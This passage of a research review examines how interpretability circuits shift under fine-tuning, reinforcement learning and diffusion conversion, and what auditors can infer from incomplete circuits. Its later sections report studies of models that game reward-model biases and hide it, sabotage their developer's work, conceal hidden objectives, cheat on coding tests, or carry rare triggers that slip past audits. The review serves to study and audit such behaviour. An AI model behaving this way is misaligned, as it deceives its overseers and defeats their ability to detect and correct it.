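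Tigges and colleagues found similar IOI algorithms in models of different sizes, which suggests that studying a small model can help with a larger one. Individual neurons seem less likely to carry over. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, counted neurons whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in an independently trained model. In language models, the count grows roughly as the 0.5th to 0.7th power of the total number of neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about a fifth of what it was. Matched neurons become more selective in larger models, which should make them easier to label, but the count doesn't show whether they are hubs.

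### Reinforcement learning spreads influence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models of about 7 billion parameters before and after this kind of training. All four had already had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Two were then trained with GRPO and one with PPO, algorithms that learn from answers the model writes during training. The fourth was trained with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected beforehand or refreshed only occasionally.

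The nodes are whole attention layers and MLP blocks. For an edge that carries an earlier block's output $O$ into a later block's input $H$, the score is

$$w = -\langle \nabla_H L,\, O\rangle,$$

which estimates how much the loss $L$ would rise without the edge. $L$ is the model's prediction error on its own answer to a mathematics question. Zhang and colleagues used only questions that both versions answered correctly, at similar length.

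They reported the average strength of the edges, an entropy and the kurtosis, which is high when a few edges are far stronger than the rest. These are the changes on one dataset, MATH, for the longest excerpts they could analyse:

| Model and training | Average strength | Entropy | Kurtosis | Effective number of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +7% | 0.27 → 0.29 | 303 → 189 | × 1.6 |
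| Mistral, PPO | +13% | 0.05 → 0.32 | 285 → 220 | × 1.3 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +24% | 0.11 → 0.20 | 1,270 → 920 | × 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −4% | 0.11 → 0.13 | 849 → 761 | × 1.1 |

The entropy is easy to misread. It describes a histogram of edge strengths, so a graph in which every edge was equally strong would have an entropy of zero, even though its influence would be spread as widely as possible. Kurtosis is a better guide to concentration. If the scores of the $N$ edges average close to zero, then

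$$\frac{\left(\sum w^2\right)^2}{\sum w^4} \approx \frac{N}{\text{kurtosis} + 3},$$

and the left side is a participation ratio with squared scores as the masses. The last column of the table comes from this formula. For DeepSeek-Math, the effective number is at most about 12 edges before reinforcement learning and 19 after, out of roughly 1,800. Influence spread out, but a small number of edges still dominated.

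Zhang and colleagues treat DPO as the exception because it didn't consistently raise average strength or entropy. But kurtosis, the measure closest to concentration, fell in all 11 of their comparisons for the DPO model, so by that measure DPO also spread influence, though usually by less. The clearest exceptions to the fall in kurtosis were in Mistral, where it rose when they analysed only the first few per cent of an answer.

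They think the cause is the variety of answers a model samples during training. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model at two sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes the answers more random). At the lower temperature, influence spread more and accuracy reached 51.2%, compared with about 36.5% at the higher one. They take this as evidence that wider pathways cause the improvement. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so the spreading could equally be a by-product of better training.

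Supervised fine-tuning may have the opposite effect, since it lowered the participation ratio of the edges in Senthil Kumar's condensation experiments. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) added many attention heads to a model's circuits for mathematics, whereas GRPO added far fewer. The number of heads in a circuit and the distribution of influence over edges can move in opposite directions, and the tasks also differed, so it is too early to say that one method concentrates influence and the other spreads it.

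### A small change to many pathways

Reinforcement learning can spread influence even if it changes only a few features. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and all its GRPO checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. Those that grew responded to things like arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and breaks between steps.

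Adding the directions of the amplified features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less, so most of this gain came from formatting. A further 2,000 training steps raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%.

This result is compatible with the previous one because Du and colleagues measured how the change was distributed over features, while Zhang and colleagues measured how influence was distributed over edges. A few features that encourage a model to write out its steps could bring many existing pathways into use. If so, a researcher's old account of the arithmetic might remain quite accurate after this training, while predictions of the model's style would not.

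### Familiar nodes with new edges

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reported in 2024 that models used the same circuit to track entities in a text before and after fine-tuning, and that the circuit worked better afterwards. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues objected that such studies used tasks the models could already do. They chose five kinds of mathematics problem that the models initially did badly on, such as finding a least common multiple.

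At each checkpoint, they took the 5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores as the circuit. They then counted how many nodes or edges entered or left the circuit from each checkpoint to the next, averaged these counts and divided the average by the number in the first circuit.

On the three tasks the paper highlights, this rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes. New nodes appeared mostly in middle and later layers, edges changed mostly in middle layers, and early layers changed little.

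Some of the difference comes from how nodes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head could lose 19 of its 20 edges without affecting the node count. Even when the nodes are stable, then, a researcher may still know which heads matter but be wrong about where their output goes. The edge changes do seem to be informative, because Wang and colleagues used them to decide which layers should get more trainable weights, and this improved accuracy by an average of 2.46% over the standard method.

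Comparisons like this are sensitive to technical choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the circuits of a dense and a weight-sparse transformer trained on short logical proofs. The important attention heads overlapped a lot when Sheng and Fu used a fixed rule to break ties between scores, but much less when they did so at random. The overlap between groups of connections was sometimes close to chance.

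They also found that reinforcement learning on proofs that combine several rules helped most in the conditions where the new circuits had the largest share of parts not found in the single-rule circuits. In a sparse model, ablating those extra parts harmed performance on the combined proofs but did little harm on the single-rule ones. Knowing fully how the model applied each rule would therefore not have been enough to know fully how it combined them.

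### Conversion to a diffusion model

A more drastic kind of training turns an ordinary left-to-right language model into a *masked diffusion model*, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two such conversions, Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and Llama-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA.

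They compared the 1,000 highest-scoring edges of each model on four tasks. IOI and choosing a later year need only the preceding text. Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target) and filling in a missing phrase depend on the whole sequence. They also calculated the average depth of the computation,

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total influence of the components in layer $l$. The numbers of shared edges below follow from their published overlaps.

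| Task | Qwen and Dream: shared edges | Depth | Llama and DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

On Countdown, a map of Qwen's most important edges would be almost useless for Dream. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps old pathways where the task allows it and reorganises them where the model needs the whole sequence. The change in depth fits this account better than the edge overlap does. Qwen and Dream share more edges for the missing phrase than for IOI, yet the computation moves up by ten layers for the missing phrase and stays at the same depth for IOI. The shared edges do matter for IOI, since removing them cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing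 as many unshared edges left it at 92.4%.

Individual components also became less specialised. In Qwen and Llama, a few components strongly favoured particular names or digits, while in the diffusion models more components had weaker preferences. This suggests lower concentration, but the evidence concerns what components output rather than their share of the influence. The edge comparison is also limited because it covers only prompts that both models answered correctly, which were about a fifth of the Countdown prompts.

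### Navigating by an old circuit

Some developers use circuits to decide which parts of a model to train. They locate the parts responsible for a skill, freeze the rest and fine-tune only those parts. This works only if the skill stays where it was. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They first fine-tuned all the weights and measured how far each circuit moved:

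$$CD = \sum_{\text{edges}} \left|I_{\text{before}} - I_{\text{after}}\right|$$

where $I$ is the effect of patching an edge. Circuits changed considerably even on tasks the models had already mastered, and attention changed more than MLP blocks did.

This distance combines the two kinds of change. If every edge doubled in strength, the distance would be large even though the edges' relative strengths stayed the same. Part of the distance may also be noise. Chen and colleagues found that attention edges kept their ranking less well than MLP edges when they tested the same model on a different sample of prompts, so attention edges would probably appear to change more even if training affected both equally.

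The practical test is more convincing. For arithmetic, they fine-tuned only the 800 components in the old circuit. This did better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Training the circuit found *after* an ordinary round of fine-tuning gave substantially better results. So the method of finding circuits was good enough to help, and the old circuit did no better than random components mainly because it was out of date. But finding the better circuit requires having already done the training once.

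Circuit maps made before fine-tuning are less unreliable for stored facts, which depend more on MLP blocks. When the aim was to make a model forget hazardous biological knowledge, training the located components made it fail 73.6% of the questions, compared with 71.6% for random components. When the aim was to remove the ability to continue repeated text, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The advantage for biological knowledge is small, and the experiment tests where to train a model rather than how to predict its behaviour. Still, a researcher who can't tell which components will matter after fine-tuning is unlikely to predict much from the ones that mattered before.

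### When a feature's label goes out of date

A feature's label can become misleading if the feature starts to respond to different inputs, even when its direction and influence stay the same. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model reconstruct the activations of its chat version about as well as the base model's own. Individual features had nevertheless begun to activate on different texts, so good reconstruction does not show that the old labels still apply. Some features came to respond to harmful instructions in the chat model, and interventions confirmed that they help to produce its refusals, a role no one would have expected from their old labels.

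Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a label is still correct. To check the label, a researcher has to look again at which texts activate the feature in the new model. In other cases, the directions change. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports this for CLIP, a model that links images with text. Its method limits the change by penalising differences between the fine-tuned model's representations and the original's.

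It may be possible to know in advance which labels to recheck. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) proposes a way to predict, before fine-tuning begins, which features will shift. In the paper, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of its features.

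## What can an auditor conclude from an incomplete circuit?

An auditor tries to estimate how a model will behave on inputs nobody has tried, including rare ones where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose a model should refuse requests for malware, and an auditor finds a circuit in which some features detect harmful requests and others make the model refuse. Most of the network is still a mystery. The auditor might want to draw any of these conclusions:

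1. The model has a mechanism that makes it refuse harmful requests.
2. That mechanism usually determines whether the model refuses.
3. Nothing else in the model can override it.

An auditor can establish from a single prompt that the mechanism exists, without understanding the rest of the network, if suppressing the features stops the refusal and restoring them brings it back.

To show that the mechanism usually determines refusals, the auditor has to test it on a representative sample of requests and measure how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Lee and colleagues mention a refusal feature that researchers found using chat data but that didn't transfer to web text in the same model.

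To show that nothing can override the mechanism, the auditor has to bound what every unmapped part could do on every possible input. That includes parts that were inactive on all the prompts examined so far. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

### Insight on a quarter of prompts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and a biased sample, so the one-quarter figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understand.

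Researchers found several pathways operating in parallel on almost every prompt. In a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals), one circuit pushed the model to comply while another pushed it to refuse. An auditor who had mapped only the refusal circuit would have found a real mechanism but could still have predicted the wrong response.

They also examined a model that, like one in the workspace study, had learned to exploit supposed biases in its scoring system. Features for these biases were active in every chat and sometimes largely controlled the behaviour. After a list of law schools, the model advised calling the emergency services in 42% of its answers and voting in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

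When the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, the bias features had only a weak influence. Stronger pathways ran directly from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate". Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so even a weak pathway can change the answer. An auditor who had found only the bias circuit would have been right that it mattered but missed most of the influence on the answer.

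Lindsey and colleagues think their method would quite likely miss computations that matter for safety, so finding no problem should change an auditor's opinion only slightly. For example, suppose an auditor starts out 10% sure that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that the audit would find such a mechanism one time in four and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability is still

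$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.75}{0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.9} \approx 7.7\%.$$

If the audit would find the mechanism 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6%. (These detection rates are invented. The share of prompts that gave insight is not a detection rate.)

### A trigger in one prompt out of 100,000

Now suppose that a circuit explains 95% of the influence on the output for ordinary prompts. One prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, perhaps an odd phrase, that activates an unmapped path and makes the model do something harmful. If $p$ is the frequency of the trigger, the circuit's average coverage is

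$$C = (1-p)\,c_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,c_{\text{trigger}}.$$

Average coverage $C$ is 94.999% if the circuit explains nothing on triggered prompts and 95.000% if it explains everything on them, so $C$ hardly depends on how well the auditor understands the triggered behaviour.

Explaining the missing 5% wouldn't help either, because the unmapped path is inactive on ordinary prompts. The auditor could reach 100% coverage of those prompts without finding it. For the same reason, ablating everything outside the circuit on ordinary prompts would not reveal the path.

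If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. The auditor would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A model that receives ten million prompts a day would encounter it about 100 times a day. The behaviour it triggers may also matter more than everything the auditor has explained. If an ordinary mistake does 1 unit of harm and happens on 1% of prompts, while a triggered mistake does 10,000 units, the average harm per prompt is 0.01 from ordinary mistakes and 0.1 from triggered ones.

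Coverage of individual prompts is more informative than the average. If coverage falls from 95% to 10% when the trigger appears, someone measuring it on every prompt while the model is in use could notice. But if 1% of ordinary prompts also have coverage that low, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real trigger.

Averages hid important evidence in a recent audit that looked only at behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained two benign versions of a Claude model and three meant to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations, but its summary and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The other two had openly sabotaged tasks or stated their intentions in some conversations, which were lost among thousands of others. A human who read the highest-scoring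 conversations classified all five models correctly. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so a rarer or better concealed behaviour would be harder to catch this way.

### Proving accuracy from a partial explanation

One way to deal with the parts of a network that nobody understands is to assume the worst about them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a formal method. They use an explanation of a model to prove a statement of the form

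$$P(\text{the model is correct}) \ge b$$

for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher $b$, or both.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP block, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to one that is smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to into the output.

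Someone who knew none of this could still prove the models' accuracy by running them on all 16.8 million possible inputs, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A shorter proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate paths. If a model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the full sequence. This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input. But if the model fails on any of the simpler sequences, the auditor has to count the full sequence as wrong, even if the model answers it correctly.

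| Type of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about some paths separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the paths | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the path around the head, with a crude error limit | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

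The models are the same throughout, so the guarantees fall because of gaps in the proofs, not because the models perform worse. The unexplained parts usually do little harm in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where their errors combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

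Concentration did help, though. The matrix that determines attention has one direction about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. In models with a higher ratio, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio explained 41% of the variation. This is some of the most direct evidence that concentration makes a network's behaviour easier to guarantee. But it doesn't show that hubs have the same benefit, because the influence was concentrated in a direction, which can involve many neurons.

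Even a high accuracy guarantee may not rule out a rare trigger. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A trigger that appears in one input out of 100,000 would affect only 168, so the guarantee would have to exceed 99.999% to rule it out. The method also works for other input distributions, so an auditor could instead prove a bound for dangerous inputs alone, but only if they can specify those inputs in advance.

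Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations. Researchers had published conflicting explanations of these networks, and the paper's new explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) formally explains how an MLP block carries out its part of modular addition, which earlier explanations had left out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations in general. That seems reasonable for small networks, but in larger ones worst-case errors accumulate, which is a serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

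### Finding a hidden objective

Audits of language models usually aim only to find out whether a problem exists. To test an auditing method, researchers can play an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other teams look for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game, using a model that exploited biases in its scoring system and had learned to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. The teams had several kinds of tools, so this success rate doesn't show how much the tools for examining the model's internals contributed.

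In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers identified interpretability tools and a search through the training data as key to winning. But they had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high. Finding a planted objective also doesn't show that the model has no others.

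### Internal tools against black-box tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger set of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

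With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, which raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations. These internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession.

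Internal evidence did help in some cases. One model was hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask the right questions. But with the best black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. On another model, which cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about programming problems, but the agent didn't guess what they meant.

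Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result earlier, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying they knew it. Sparse autoencoders and other internal tools consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but making the model continue a sentence such as "My secret is:" worked better.

These audits look for what a model is hiding. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for inspecting a model's internals help someone predict its decisions on new inputs, which is closer to the subject of this report. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of one of these tools, and then predicted others.

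Some models had learned to explain their rule correctly, and asking them for it worked at least as well as any internal tool. The results below are for models that had not learned to explain their rule. The last two columns give a score for identifying the facts in the rule, where 100 means a perfect match.

| Facts in the rule | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, circuit tracing | Accuracy, RelP | Facts found, examples only | Facts found, RelP |
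|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 92.5 | 98.6 |
| 2 | 83.9% | 79.2% | 90.4% | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| 3 | 64.5% | 65.0% | 70.9% | 44.5 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 57.2% | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0 | 56.7 |

RelP, one of the two scoring methods that Li and Subramani compared, helped most. Circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that RelP's scores mainly reflected whether a fact was part of the rule, while the autoencoders' scores hardly reflected this.

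For the rules with four facts, RelP made the agent much better at identifying which facts mattered but improved its predictions by less than four percentage points. To predict a decision, the agent also needed to know the thresholds and how the facts combined.

The agent couldn't choose its own examples, and the models were small, so better results may be possible. The training may also have made the models unrealistic. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that 80 of the *Pando* models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and that their written reasoning looked quite different from the original model's. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained these models on the same rules with DPO, which did less damage. The *logit lens*, one of the internal tools, reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final ones. It tended to improve most at recovering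 the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some tools may do better on undamaged models than these benchmarks indicate.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Internal tools might also do worse on natural behaviours than on planted ones, because the narrow training used to plant a behaviour can leave obvious traces in a model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour in models' answers to real users. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

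They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use sparse autoencoders or one of two tools that describe activations in words. None of these three tools improved its predictions for either model tested, and the result was similar when other AI models made the predictions.

The tools usually detected the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never how they were connected. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. An auditor who sees which features are active still has to guess which ones matter, which a circuit should show. But Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent ablate or patch anything, because that could have come too close to running the experiment it had to predict. Their result is therefore evidence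 against relying on lists of active features, but much weaker evidence about circuits that researchers have confirmed with interventions.
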